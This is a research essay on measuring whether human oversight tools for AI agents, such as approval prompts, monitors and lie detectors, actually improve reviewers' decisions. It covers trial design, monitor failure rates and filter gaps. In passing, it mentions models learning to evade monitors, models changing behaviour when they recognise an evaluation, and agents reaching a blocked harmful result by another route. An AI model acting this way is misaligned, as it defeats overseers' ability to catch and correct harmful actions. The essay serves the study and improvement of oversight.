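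Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including confirmed accidents, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. They judged that failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 reports, users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine while the script contains code that the user never sees.

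These counts don't measure how often approval fails, because people rarely post about a prompt that worked and no one knows how many ordinary sessions to compare with the 290 reports. The 80 reports also don't show that prompts would have prevented the harm, since the users might have approved the same actions one at a time. But the reports do show that some prompts leave out information that even an attentive user would need.

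Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that an approval prompt can give only the appearance of supervision if the user can't tell what the agent has done or change its course. They also argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee, which fits the earlier evidence on automation bias. However, this kind of fieldwork can't measure how much worse people become at catching mistakes as agents improve.

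Zhong and colleagues propose making an agent's changes provisional until the user accepts them. The user can then review which files changed instead of guessing what a command will do. They tested this on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, and in eight the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent took the harmful changes to be part of the task, so preventing the harm would depend on the user spotting them in the final review.

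## Does every oversight tool need its own impact test?

The experiments so far suggest an argument for testing every oversight tool with the people who will use it:

1. An oversight tool is worth having only if overseers decide better with it than without it.
2. Accuracy doesn't settle whether they will, because the result also depends on how they respond to the tool and how well they decide alone.
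3. Experiments on other tools can't yet predict those responses reliably.
4. So developers should test each tool with overseers before anyone relies on it.

Strong evidence shows that accuracy isn't enough. The kidney alert and the Rotterdam fever model were both accurate, but patients did no better with either.

However, a tool can be worth having just because it saves work, as automated review did in Yan's experiment. Its developer still needs to test it with people to know that it doesn't make decisions worse.

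Other experiments might be able to predict how people will respond, since some patterns recur. For example, people who see an AI's verdict tend to do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong. If researchers knew the size of such effects, they could calculate a tool's impact from its accuracy. But the sizes vary a lot, even for a single tool. The evidence display in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study seemed to help new raters but had no clear benefit for practised ones.

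Even if all the premises are true, an oversight tool needs its own impact test only if the test is worth its cost. A test is worth its cost if the chance that it changes the developer's plans, multiplied by the harm that change would prevent, is greater than the cost. For example, a $50,000 test with a 20% chance of changing the plans is worth running if the change would prevent more than $250,000 of harm. When a tool's mistakes do little harm, a test will often not be worth running.

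### Objections to testing every tool

Developers produce too many tools, and too many versions of each, to run a trial of every one. Kappen and colleagues accept this about medical prediction models and ask how to choose which ones to trial. For AI oversight, a good approach is to test each way of using a tool, rather than every tool. A way of using a tool includes what overseers see, what they can do about it, and who they are. Several monitors that feed the same alert screen could share one test if they make similar kinds of mistakes at similar rates.

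Tools may also change before a trial ends. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses how outside evaluators could inspect AI companies, warns that findings about internal monitoring can quickly become outdated. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, built a classifier to monitor it, and extended its monitoring to most other internal use of AI agents. A trial as long as the Utrecht nausea trial, which took 22 months, would be far too slow for tools that change this quickly.

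Evidence gathered before a tool changes can still be useful. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide whether an AI agent and its human reviewers are together reliable enough for a job. They sort changes by how much work has to be redone. If only the required reliability changes, developers can recalculate from old records. If the scoring method changes, they can rescore saved runs that contain enough information. If the agent, its tools or the kind of case changes, they must run the agent again.

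The same approach would work for tests with people. If a retrained monitor has similar error rates and the same screen, evaluators only need to measure its accuracy again, but they need to test a new screen with new participants.

A large change in false alarms should also trigger a new test, even if the monitor catches as much as before. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) studied lie detectors, programs that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether its answer is deceptive. When set to catch 90% of deceptive answers, a detector trained on similar material wrongly flagged 0.3% of one model's honest answers, while a detector trained on different material flagged up to 14%. For a second model, the rate rose from 1.9% to at least 43%. The extra false alarms could overwhelm overseers who coped well with the original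 detector.

Another serious objection is that real harm is so rare that a trial of ordinary work might never include any. Testers can address this by planting harmful cases with known answers, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands.

Poor accuracy can rule out a tool without any test on people. A monitor can directly help an overseer stop only the harmful actions that it flags and she would otherwise miss. If there are almost none of these, a trial would be a waste of money, unless the tool might save time. False alarms can rule a tool out too. If 1% of answers are deceptive, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 43% of honest ones, only about one flag in 50 will be correct. Accuracy figures are therefore a good way to reject tools early, but they can't show that the remaining ones help.

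Finally, some tools act without a person. The relevant test for an automatic gate like the one Hossain and colleagues built is how much harm it prevents and how much useful work it blocks. If users can override the gate or switch it off, as many Claude Code users have done with permission prompts, the test also has to account for their behaviour.

### How far does the comparison with medicine hold?

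The case for testing people as well as tools comes largely from medicine, which differs from AI oversight in several ways.

Experiments on AI oversight usually cost much less than medical trials, so cost is a weaker excuse for skipping them. The Utrecht team needed thousands of surgical patients, while Hossain and colleagues needed only 80 volunteers, and a wrong approval in their experiment could not hurt anyone. Studying oversight inside a company can still be expensive. *Embedded Assessments* describes how the evaluation group METR and the safety group Redwood Research reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, an AI company. The visit grew from two planned days to six, and the AI-assisted analysis alone cost about $400,000.

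Someone testing an AI oversight tool can plant a harmful action and so know the right answer with more certainty than a doctor reading an X-ray, which can miss a fracture. In real use, however, mistakes can be harder to discover than in medicine. Patients with missed fractures often come back in pain, but nobody may ever find out that an agent sabotaged an experiment. Some harms are also hard to define. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that fairness has several definitions, which no system can satisfy all at once. These problems make it hard to measure a tool's effect on real harm the way a medical trial measures effects on patients' health.

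Harmful agent actions are also much rarer than nausea after surgery and most other outcomes in the medical trials, so a larger share of a monitor's flags are false alarms. The monitor's impact therefore depends more on how overseers respond to its flags, which makes accuracy an even worse guide to impact than it is in medicine.

An AI system may adapt to its overseer, which has no real equivalent in medicine. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite research in which models trained to evade monitors learned to do so. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. A test in which overseers catch ordinary planted cases may therefore be a poor guide to how they would do against a model that is trying to fool them. This is a good reason to distrust old results and easy test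 cases, but not to rely on accuracy figures instead, because adaptation makes those unreliable too.

Medical researchers can also spend years testing a formula that stays the same, but AI developers rarely can. This difference and the low cost of experiments favour shorter, more frequent tests than in medicine.

### Cheaper steps before a full test

Kappen and colleagues recommend considering a decision model before a trial, which means combining existing evidence to estimate what a tool could achieve. For a monitor, the formula from the first section gives a break-even point. If *s* is the monitor's sensitivity, *m* the share of missed harmful actions that the overseer stops anyway, and *u* the share she would stop without the monitor, then the share of flagged harmful actions she stops must exceed

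(*u* − (1 − *s*)*m*) / *s*

With a sensitivity of 83% and *m* at 10%, she must stop more than 46% of the flagged harmful actions if she would stop 40% of all harmful actions without the monitor, and more than 64% if she would stop 55%. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 76% of harmful requests when they saw correct summaries, while Anthropic's testers refused 14% of dangerous commands without any warning. Neither figure comes from people who saw a real monitor's flags, so the break-even point is mainly useful for identifying what to measure next, which is how often people stop the harmful actions that a real monitor flags.

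Chatrath and colleagues used a more detailed model of this kind. They had 16 AI systems answer questions about 750 cases from hospital records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Answers with low stated confidence would go to a human reviewer. Without review, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To reach 76% accuracy, a human would have to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong, a difference that the accuracy figures alone don't show.

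However, no one reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. If reviewers got only 70% right, overall reliability would fall by about 8 points with GPT-5.4 and 6 with Sonnet 5, more than the 5-point margin the researchers had built in. Accuracy of 70% is plausible for some tasks, since Jain and colleagues' raters scored about that on sentences the AI was unsure of, although clinicians checking records might do better. Chatrath and colleagues state that their results depend on the assumed accuracy, and their method includes finding the lowest reviewer accuracy at which an arrangement would still pass.

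Silent running is another step that takes little effort. Developers run the tool on real cases but hide its output from overseers, as the kidney-alert researchers did for half of their patients. This shows how many flags the tool would raise and whether overseers already catch the same cases, but not how overseers would respond to the flags. It is also hard to justify with a monitor that could prevent serious harm, because no company should knowingly let a dangerous action go ahead just to collect data.

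Saved runs can replace live ones when review happens only after the agent has finished. Developers can then try different rules for choosing which cases to review, without running the agent again. Chatrath and colleagues point out that when an overseer can step in partway through, her decision changes what the agent does next. If she refuses a command, the agent may try another approach, which the saved run doesn't contain.

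Small laboratory studies can reveal problems that none of these methods would. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI coding agents. They ran tests and inspected results, but often didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden fault, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, though their success at finding faults varied widely. A developer who measured only activity or confidence would have thought the oversight was working.

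A test with a few dozen people can reveal a confusing screen, but it is seldom large enough to show that a tool helps. The test tasks may also differ from real work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI is either largely conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks with indirect measures of success.

### Can simulated reviewers replace people?

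Hollinsworth and colleagues used simulated reviewers to test a method for training models to be honest. A lie detector checks the model's answers. Flagged answers go to an expensive, trusted reviewer, and the rest go to a cheap one who is easier to fool. The model is then trained on the reviewers' preferences. They report that "expensive human labelers can be removed entirely" from this stage without a significant increase in deception, which could give the impression that they tested human reviewers.

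In fact, a formula made every choice. Each answer had a score, and the probability of preferring the truthful answer to the deceptive one was

*e*^*T* / (*e*^*T* + *e*^*D*)

where *T* is the truthful answer's score and *D* the deceptive one's. Truthful answers always scored 1, lies that the detector missed scored 2, and lies that it flagged scored −1. The simulated reviewers therefore preferred a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time and a flagged lie 12% of the time.

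This is a reasonable way to study how a detector's mistakes affect training. With 99% sensitivity, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest model in one family to 14% for the largest. But the study provides no evidence that real experts would reject flagged lies 88% of the time. Truthful answers also kept their score of 1 when the detector flagged them, so false alarms could take up the simulated expert's time but never mislead it. In the prescribing experiment, false alarms often misled the medical students.

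The finding that developers can do without the expert is similarly limited, because it doesn't show what a real expert would have added. The simulated expert nearly always rejected flagged lies, so having the system reject every flagged answer gives almost the same result when false alarms are rare.

Simulated reviewers are most useful for showing which assumptions matter. Hollinsworth and colleagues' method could be rerun with experts who accept 30% or 50% of flagged lies, to find the rate at which training starts to fail. If AI models replaced the formula as reviewers, the results would still need to be checked against people. In Carro and colleagues' debate experiments, one AI judge became more accurate after debates and another much less accurate.

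### Which tools need a full test?

A full impact test is worth running when mistakes would be serious or hard to undo, the result depends on a person's judgement, and nobody has tested that way of using the tool with similar people. If any of these conditions isn't met, a more limited test is usually enough. The table applies this rule to four cases.

| Tool | Serious mistakes? | Depends on human judgement? | New way of using it? | Reasonable test |
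|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI comments on code that a programmer will revise and test | Usually not | Yes | No | A small study, then data from normal use |
| An automatic gate that users can't override | Yes | No | Possibly | Harm prevented and useful work blocked |
| A retrained monitor that feeds an alert screen already tested with its users | Yes | Yes | No | New accuracy figures and some planted cases |
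| Summaries of consequences on approval prompts for an agent with access to live data | Yes | Yes | Yes | A full impact test |

The hardest part is deciding what counts as new. A lower threshold that triples the number of flags should count, even if the screen looks the same, because overseers will have less time for each one. Moving a tool from specialists to ordinary users should also count.

### What the law requires

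The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring evidence about overseers. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

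The article doesn't specify a test of whether overseers catch the system's mistakes. A regulator could still reasonably ask for one, because it is hard to show that people can oversee a system effectively without measuring how well they do it.

These duties don't apply yet. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. European standards bodies are writing detailed standards, and companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the rules. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems,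 on quality management. The unpublished standards could still include tests with overseers.

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist, asking whether overseers are trained and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could run experiments, watching overseers at work and recording whether they notice errors and step in correctly. Checklists take few resources, but an overseer who never catches anything could pass one. Experiments give better evidence, but they need expertise, their results may not apply to other settings, and it is unclear how often to repeat them.

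Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. The stakes would be a better basis for deciding when to run one, because even a perfect checklist score is weak evidence that overseers catch mistakes.

### What AI companies measure

In their public reports, AI companies mostly measure what their monitors detect. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, looks at systems that check AI agents' work afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI both test their systems with synthetic attacks, made-up records of an agent doing something harmful. GovAI knew of no other companies that had published information about this kind of monitoring.

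Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but not how many get through later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything that employees had independently flagged. As GovAI points out, this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. GovAI wants companies to report what share of synthetic attacks reaches reviewers, what share of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes.

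The filters matter a great deal because people review so few transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50, or one in 2,000. They also infer from OpenAI's reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs were escalated for review. Oversight could still be good if most flags are false alarms and the filters keep the important ones. But if monitors flag 90% of attacks, filters pass on half of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks they see, people will identify only 36% of attacks. Reporting only the monitors' 90% detection rate would therefore overstate how many attacks people identify.

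Anthropic's test with planted commands measured people's decisions, but not how they respond to a monitor's warnings. Work on public services has the same gap. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested which of an AI system's outputs would go to human reviewers but didn't observe what the reviewers decided. It recommends observing those decisions next.

Companies that already have synthetic attacks could measure this with little extra work. If Anthropic added five of these attacks a week to the 50 transcripts that people review, it would have about 260 results within a year.

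## What should an impact test compare and measure?

Those 260 results would show how often Anthropic's reviewers recognise attacks, but not whether the monitors improve their judgement. To learn that, Anthropic would also need people to judge similar transcripts without the monitors' output.

Suppose a company's coding agents propose changes to its live systems, and staff reviewers approve or block each one. An engineer has built a tool to help them. For each change, the tool collects relevant facts, such as which files the agent has read and where it would send data, and estimates the chance that the change is harmful. It flags the change if that chance is above a threshold. The company wants to know whether reviewers would decide better with the tool, so it prepares a test that mixes ordinary changes with planted harmful ones.

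### Choosing the comparisons

The table gives invented results for six ways of deciding. The fifth uses an assistive version of the tool and the sixth a directive one.

| Who decides | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (every action goes ahead) | 0% | 0% |
| The tool, blocking whatever it flags | 80% | 8% |
| Reviewers working as usual | 40% | 1% |
| Reviewers with the tool's facts only | 47% | 1.3% |
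| Reviewers with the facts, flags and risk scores | 50% | 1.5% |
| Reviewers with all of these and a recommendation | 70% | 5% |

The most important comparison is between reviewers who have the tool and reviewers working as usual. Kappen and colleagues recommend this comparison because doctors already use their judgement, so a prediction model is useful only for what it adds to that judgement. For the company, usual practice includes the agent's log, internal search and any chatbot that reviewers normally consult. Taking these away from the comparison group would exaggerate the tool's benefit.

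The first two rows need no participants, because the company can work them out from the list of test actions. Letting every action go ahead is the deference baseline, since an agent's proposal implies that the action is fine. If 1% of actions are harmful, this policy stops none of them but is right 99% of the time, compared with 98.4% for reviewers working as usual. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor outcome measure for this kind of test.

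The second row shows what the tool would do without people. Reviewers who get its recommendations stop fewer harmful actions than the tool would alone, but they also block fewer harmless ones. If the tool does better alone, the company should ask whether reviewers need to see every flag.

Reviewers who get only the facts see everything the tool has collected, without flags, scores or a recommendation. The facts alone produce seven of the ten points that the assistive version adds. If a real test came out like this, the company might do nearly as well by improving its logs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, recommends giving the comparison group the same screen with the AI features disabled, so that a better layout doesn't count as a benefit of AI. This is a good way to find out why a tool works, but the company's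 staff don't have that screen today. To decide whether to adopt the tool, the company still needs to compare it with usual practice.

The assistive and directive versions should be separate arms because people may respond to them very differently. The Utrecht studies tested the two formats in different periods, but the company can test them at the same time by randomising reviewers between them. Researchers can vary other kinds of support in the same way. For example, Wallace and colleagues describe a pneumonia trial that introduced a guideline, which included a prediction rule, at low, moderate or high intensity.

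Each extra arm leaves fewer reviewers for the others. A company with few reviewers should probably first compare usual practice with the version it is most likely to adopt, and test the rest later.

### Randomising cases, people or teams

If the company randomises cases, each reviewer sees the tool's output for about half of the actions. This is efficient because strict and lenient reviewers contribute equally to both halves. The Dane County bail trial worked this way.

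However, it allows the carry-over that the Utrecht team avoided by randomising anaesthetists instead of patients. After a week of flags on uploads to outside servers, a reviewer may start checking every upload even when the tool is off, which makes the tool look less useful than it is. Another may come to rely on the flags and read less carefully without them, which makes the tool look more useful than it is. The screen should at least show whether the tool is on, so that reviewers don't mistake a hidden flag for a clean result.

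Actions in the same session are also connected, because a reviewer who sees a flag on one action will be suspicious of the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to first arrests partly to keep earlier cases from influencing later ones. The company could address the same problem by randomising whole sessions.

When a company randomly assigns reviewers to work with or without the tool, colleagues in the two groups still talk to each other. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological risks, warns that participants may share information and that people in the comparison group may use commercial AI tools outside the test. The company should record such use because it narrows the difference between the groups.

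Randomising whole teams limits this sharing. Cowley and colleagues similarly recommend randomising whole centres in medical trials, and cite a rule of thumb that each arm needs at least four. Few companies have the eight separate review teams that a two-arm test would then need. When there are few teams, the arms can also differ by chance, and this can happen even with many more units. The Utrecht team randomised 79 anaesthetists, yet day patients made up 38% of patients in the group with the model and 27% in the other.

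The 2026 guidelines recommend choosing the unit of randomisation according to how far the effects can spread. If the test takes each reviewer an afternoon, randomising individual reviewers is probably enough. Cowley and colleagues likewise accept randomising individual patients or clinicians when the outcome is a decision rather than what happens to the patient later. In a trial that runs for months in ordinary work, colleagues have much more time to learn from each other, so randomising teams is safer.

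If the company plans to give every team the tool anyway, it can use a stepped rollout, which medical researchers call a stepped-wedge trial. All teams start without the tool, and the company switches it on for a few at a time in random order. With eight teams, two might start each month. The company can then compare each team's results with its own earlier results and with those of teams still waiting. Every team will have the tool by the end, so this design suits a tool that has already done well in a small test and is a poor choice for one that might make decisions worse.

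The waiting teams are essential because reviewers and agents change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. They approved a larger share of the agents' code as they gained experience, while approval of human-written code fell over the same period. The reviewers may have become less careful, but all four agents received updates in 2025, so the agents' code may have improved. If a company had introduced a flagging tool halfway through, a before-and-after comparison could have made the tool appear to cause the extra approvals.

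### Running the tool silently for the comparison group

Kappen and colleagues advise researchers to collect all the data needed to calculate the model's score for the comparison group too. The company can do this by running the tool silently while that group's reviewers work as usual. It can then compare how the two groups handle the actions the tool flags and those it misses. The 40% and 70% in the first table come from these invented figures.

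| Harmful actions | Stopped by reviewers working as usual | Stopped by reviewers with recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Those the tool flags (80% of them) | 42.5% | 85% |
| Those the tool misses (20% of them) | 30% | 10% |
| All | 40% | 70% |

The tool doubles the share of flagged harmful actions that reviewers stop. But reviewers with the tool do much worse than those without it on the harmful actions it misses, probably because they take the lack of a flag as a sign of safety. Without the silent scores, the company would know only that reviewers with the tool stop 10% of these missed actions, and might conclude that the actions are hard to spot.

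The company should also split the results for harmless actions by whether the tool flagged them. A reviewer who blocks a harmless action after a false flag has followed bad advice, while one who blocks an unflagged harmless action has made the mistake independently. A better flagging threshold might prevent the first mistake but not the second.

Kappen and colleagues also recommend analysing a tool's effect at different scores as well as on average. An oversight tool might lead reviewers to block more of the actions it scores as dangerous and fewer of those it scores as safe. The total number of blocks could then stay the same even if most of these changes were improvements.

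In live work, a hidden flag could concern a catastrophic action, so the company could automatically block actions with extremely high scores in both groups and run the comparison on the rest. The test would then not measure how reviewers handle the most suspicious actions.

Before the test begins, it would also help to record how reviewers make decisions. Kappen and colleagues could not tell whether anaesthetists without the model gave higher-risk patients more drugs because of their own expertise, what they learned from colleagues who had the model, or knowing they were being studied. Observations from before the trial would have helped to separate these explanations. Kappen and colleagues also advise collecting data on the steps between a prediction and its effect. The company could do this by logging whether reviewers open the tool's facts and interviewing some of them afterwards.

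### Measuring decisions and harm

The two main outcomes are the share of harmful actions that people approve and the share of harmless actions that they block. Cowley and colleagues describe similar measures for prediction rules in medicine. A rule's *safety* is the share of patients with the condition who get the right intervention, and its *efficiency* is the share of patients without the condition who are spared the intervention.

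The company must check that reviewers block the harmful action itself, not just something else in the same session. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares several automated approvers for coding agents. TS-Guard blocked at least one command in 87% of tasks, but it blocked the command that caused the harm in only 9% of dangerous tasks. It also made false blocks in 9% of the harmless versions of those tasks. Another approver, CAPER, blocked at least one command in 35% of tasks. It blocked the harmful command in 63% of dangerous tasks and made false blocks in 2% of the harmless versions. A test that counted only interrupted tasks would have made TS-Guard look like the better safeguard.

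The company should also count all the time reviewers spend, including time spent on false alarms, because a tool can be worth having just for the work it saves.

Reviewers should also say how sure they are of each decision. If they are 90% sure on average but right in only 75% of cases, they are overconfident, and the company can check whether the tool makes this worse. How sure they are when they approve a harmful action is especially important, since a reviewer who feels sure has little reason to ask a colleague.

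The company should also inspect the final state of the test environment, because none of these outcomes measures how much harm followed. An agent may reach the same harmful result another way after a reviewer blocks one command, or it may undo damage that a reviewer let through. *Shall We Approve?* includes a system called YoloFS, which has no approver but lets agents revert their changes. Harm remained at the end of three of the 66 dangerous runs in which the agent reverted something, and 33 of the 36 in which it didn't. A test that counted blocked commands would have scored this system at zero. Whoever judges the harm shouldn't know which reviewers had the tool, because knowing could affect their judgement.

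In live work, nobody sees what a blocked action would have done, but randomly assigning the tool still makes it possible to measure the *difference* in error rates between reviewers with and without it, as in the bail trial. This works only if the tool affects outcomes solely through reviewers' decisions. An agent might behave differently if it could tell that its reviewer had the tool, and the comparison would then no longer isolate the reviewer's judgement.

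Live data can't give an exact error rate for the tool acting alone, because when a reviewer blocks an action that the tool would have allowed, no one knows whether it would have been harmful. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead calculate a range for the difference between the tool's errors and people's. The range tends to be narrower when the tool and people mostly agree. Researchers can also apply this method to a tool that wasn't part of the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied it to a large language model and found that replacing the judge with the model would have led to worse decisions.

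### Weighing missed harm against false blocks

In the invented results, the directive version stops more harmful actions than the assistive one but also blocks more harmless ones. To choose between them, the company has to decide how bad each mistake is. Let *b* be the base rate, *S* the share of harmful actions stopped, *F* the share of harmless actions blocked, and *w* the cost of one false block as a fraction of the cost of one missed harmful action. The net benefit per 1,000 actions is

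1,000 × [*bS* − *w*(1 − *b*)*F*]

Net benefit is the number of harmful actions stopped, minus a penalty for false blocks. A net benefit of 4 is as good as stopping four harmful actions with no false blocks. Ben-Michael and colleagues instead add up missed harmful actions and false blocks, weighting each by how bad it is, which ranks the options in the same order.

The next table applies the formula to the first table's results, assuming 1% of actions are harmful. In the third column, missing a harmful action is as bad as 20 false blocks (*w* = 1/20), and in the last column, it is as bad as 10 (*w* = 1/10).

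| Who decides | Harmful actions stopped and harmless ones blocked, per 1,000 | Net benefit if one miss equals 20 false blocks | Net benefit if one miss equals 10 false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers working as usual | 4 and 10 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Reviewers with the assistive version | 5 and 15 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Reviewers with the directive version | 7 and 50 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| The tool alone | 8 and 79 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

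If a miss is as bad as ten false blocks, the assistive version is best and the directive version is worse than having no tool. The two versions are equally good when a miss is as bad as about 17 false blocks, and the directive version is best when it is as bad as 20. If the company thought a miss was as bad as 30 or more, it would do best to let the tool decide alone.

The company should choose a weight before it sees the results, because otherwise it could pick one that favours the version it already prefers. It should also report net benefit over a range of weights, since managers may reasonably disagree. An average could hide some very serious harms. Chatrath and colleagues' framework for approving agents allows for a separate limit on the chance of a specified severe event, which an option must meet however good its average is.

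Net benefit also depends heavily on the base rate, *b*. Planted cases may make harmful actions more common in a test than in real work, so the company should take *S* and *F* from the test but use its best estimate of *b* from real work. That estimate may be very low. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag only one or two transcripts per thousand, and some of those flags are presumably false alarms. If one action in 1,000 were harmful instead of one in 100, the directive version would be better than the assistive one only if a miss were worse than about 175 false blocks.

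### Analysing repeated decisions

If 20 reviewers each judge the same 100 actions, the resulting 2,000 decisions aren't independent pieces of evidence. One reviewer may block almost anything unfamiliar, and one planted attack may be so obvious that everyone stops it. If a few strict reviewers happened to get the tool, a company that simply compared decisions made with and without it could mistake their strictness for the tool's effect.

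*Mixed-effects analysis* deals with this by giving each reviewer and each action its own starting point. In a simple version,

log-odds of blocking = average + tool's effect + reviewer's strictness + how suspicious the action looks

where the log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of blocking divided by the chance of approving. The "fixed" effects are the ones the company wants to know, such as the tool's effect. The "random" effects describe how much reviewers and actions vary. The model uses that variation to work out how uncertain the tool's effect is, and it usually gives a wider interval than an analysis that treats every decision as independent.

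The company should estimate the tool's effect separately for harmful and harmless actions, because a good tool makes reviewers block more harmful actions and fewer harmless ones. It can also let the effect vary with the tool's score, as Kappen and colleagues did when they analysed their two studies together. With enough reviewers, it can let the effect vary between people, to check whether, for example, the tool helps newcomers but hinders experts.

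The company should count repeated runs of an agent on the same task as one case, as Chatrath and colleagues do, because ten attempts at one task are weak evidence of how reviewers would handle ten different tasks. It should also choose the flagging threshold using one set of cases and test it on another, just as researchers validate a prediction rule on new patients.

### Registering the plan and reporting the result

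With six ways of deciding and at least as many outcomes, some comparison will probably favour the tool by chance. Researchers usually guard against this with advance registration, which means putting a dated plan in a public registry before collecting data. The plan should name one primary outcome, such as the difference in net benefit between the directive version and usual practice when a miss is as bad as 20 false blocks. It should also specify which participants the analysis will exclude and which other comparisons matter. The company can still explore the data, as long as it labels those findings as exploratory. If publishing the planted attacks would help attackers, the company can publish the plan and keep the attacks private.

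*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that the main analysis count everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the tool. The effect of providing a tool depends partly on how many reviewers ignore it, and leaving those reviewers out would show only how it works for willing users. The guidelines also recommend requiring a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, before claiming a new effect. That is sensible for a general claim that flagging tools improve oversight, but it seems too strict for one company deciding whether to switch on a cheap tool, because the company could miss harm that the tool would have caught while it waits for such strong evidence. No one has yet tested whether following these guidelines improves studies.

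Medical checklists can help with the report. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out DECIDE-AI, a checklist for small, early studies of AI tools in real patient care. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. It asks researchers to describe current practice, the intended users and how the tool will fit into their work. The company could use it for a first trial with a few reviewers, when the aim is to find confusing screens and unsafe habits.

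For a full randomised trial, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) adds 14 items to CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting medical trials. Under these items, a trial report should give the version of the algorithm, the skills users need, how people and the AI interact, and an analysis of the AI's errors. For the error analysis, the company would have to describe which harmful actions its tool missed, and it could add what reviewers did about them. The checklist covers only reporting, so a badly designed trial could satisfy every item.

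The 2026 guidelines also give a template for stating a result, which makes it harder to claim too much. The company's result might read: "Among 40 staff reviewing our coding agents, assignment to the directive version raised the share of planted harmful actions stopped by 30 percentage points (95% interval 18 to 42) over eight weeks, compared with usual practice." Applying this result to another company's reviewers, or to attacks by an agent trying to avoid detection, would require further evidence.

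## Which cases, how many people and how long does an impact test need?

The company in this example can't rely on its agents to take enough harmful actions for a test. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that each of 40 reviewers judges 20 actions a day. In an eight-week test, the reviewers would see about 32 harmful actions in total, or 16 per group if half the reviewers had the tool. The company would also struggle to count how many harmful actions the reviewers approved, because some would do damage that nobody noticed.

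Planted cases solve both problems because the company decides how many to include and knows the right answer to each. The company must make sure that a planted action does nothing if a reviewer approves it.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. The planted cases had invented names and patient numbers. The radiologists had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising a planted case. They learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report. The planted cases raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, probably too small a change to affect how the radiologists worked.

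### Do people miss harmful cases more often when they are rare?

A company that wants a quicker answer could make half of its test cases harmful, as Hossain and colleagues did in their approval-prompt experiment. But people miss rare things more often than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment to show this in visual search, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

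Evans and colleagues found a similar gap among experts. Nine months after the planting ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the group had missed 30% of the same cancers at work. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed at work, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

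The laboratory and the clinic differed in the consequences of a report as well as in how common cancer was. In the laboratory, a radiologist could report a doubtful spot without sending a real woman for more tests, which might have made reporting easier. Evans and colleagues accept that the comparison is a compromise, because nobody could raise the cancer rate in a real clinic to 50% without the staff noticing.

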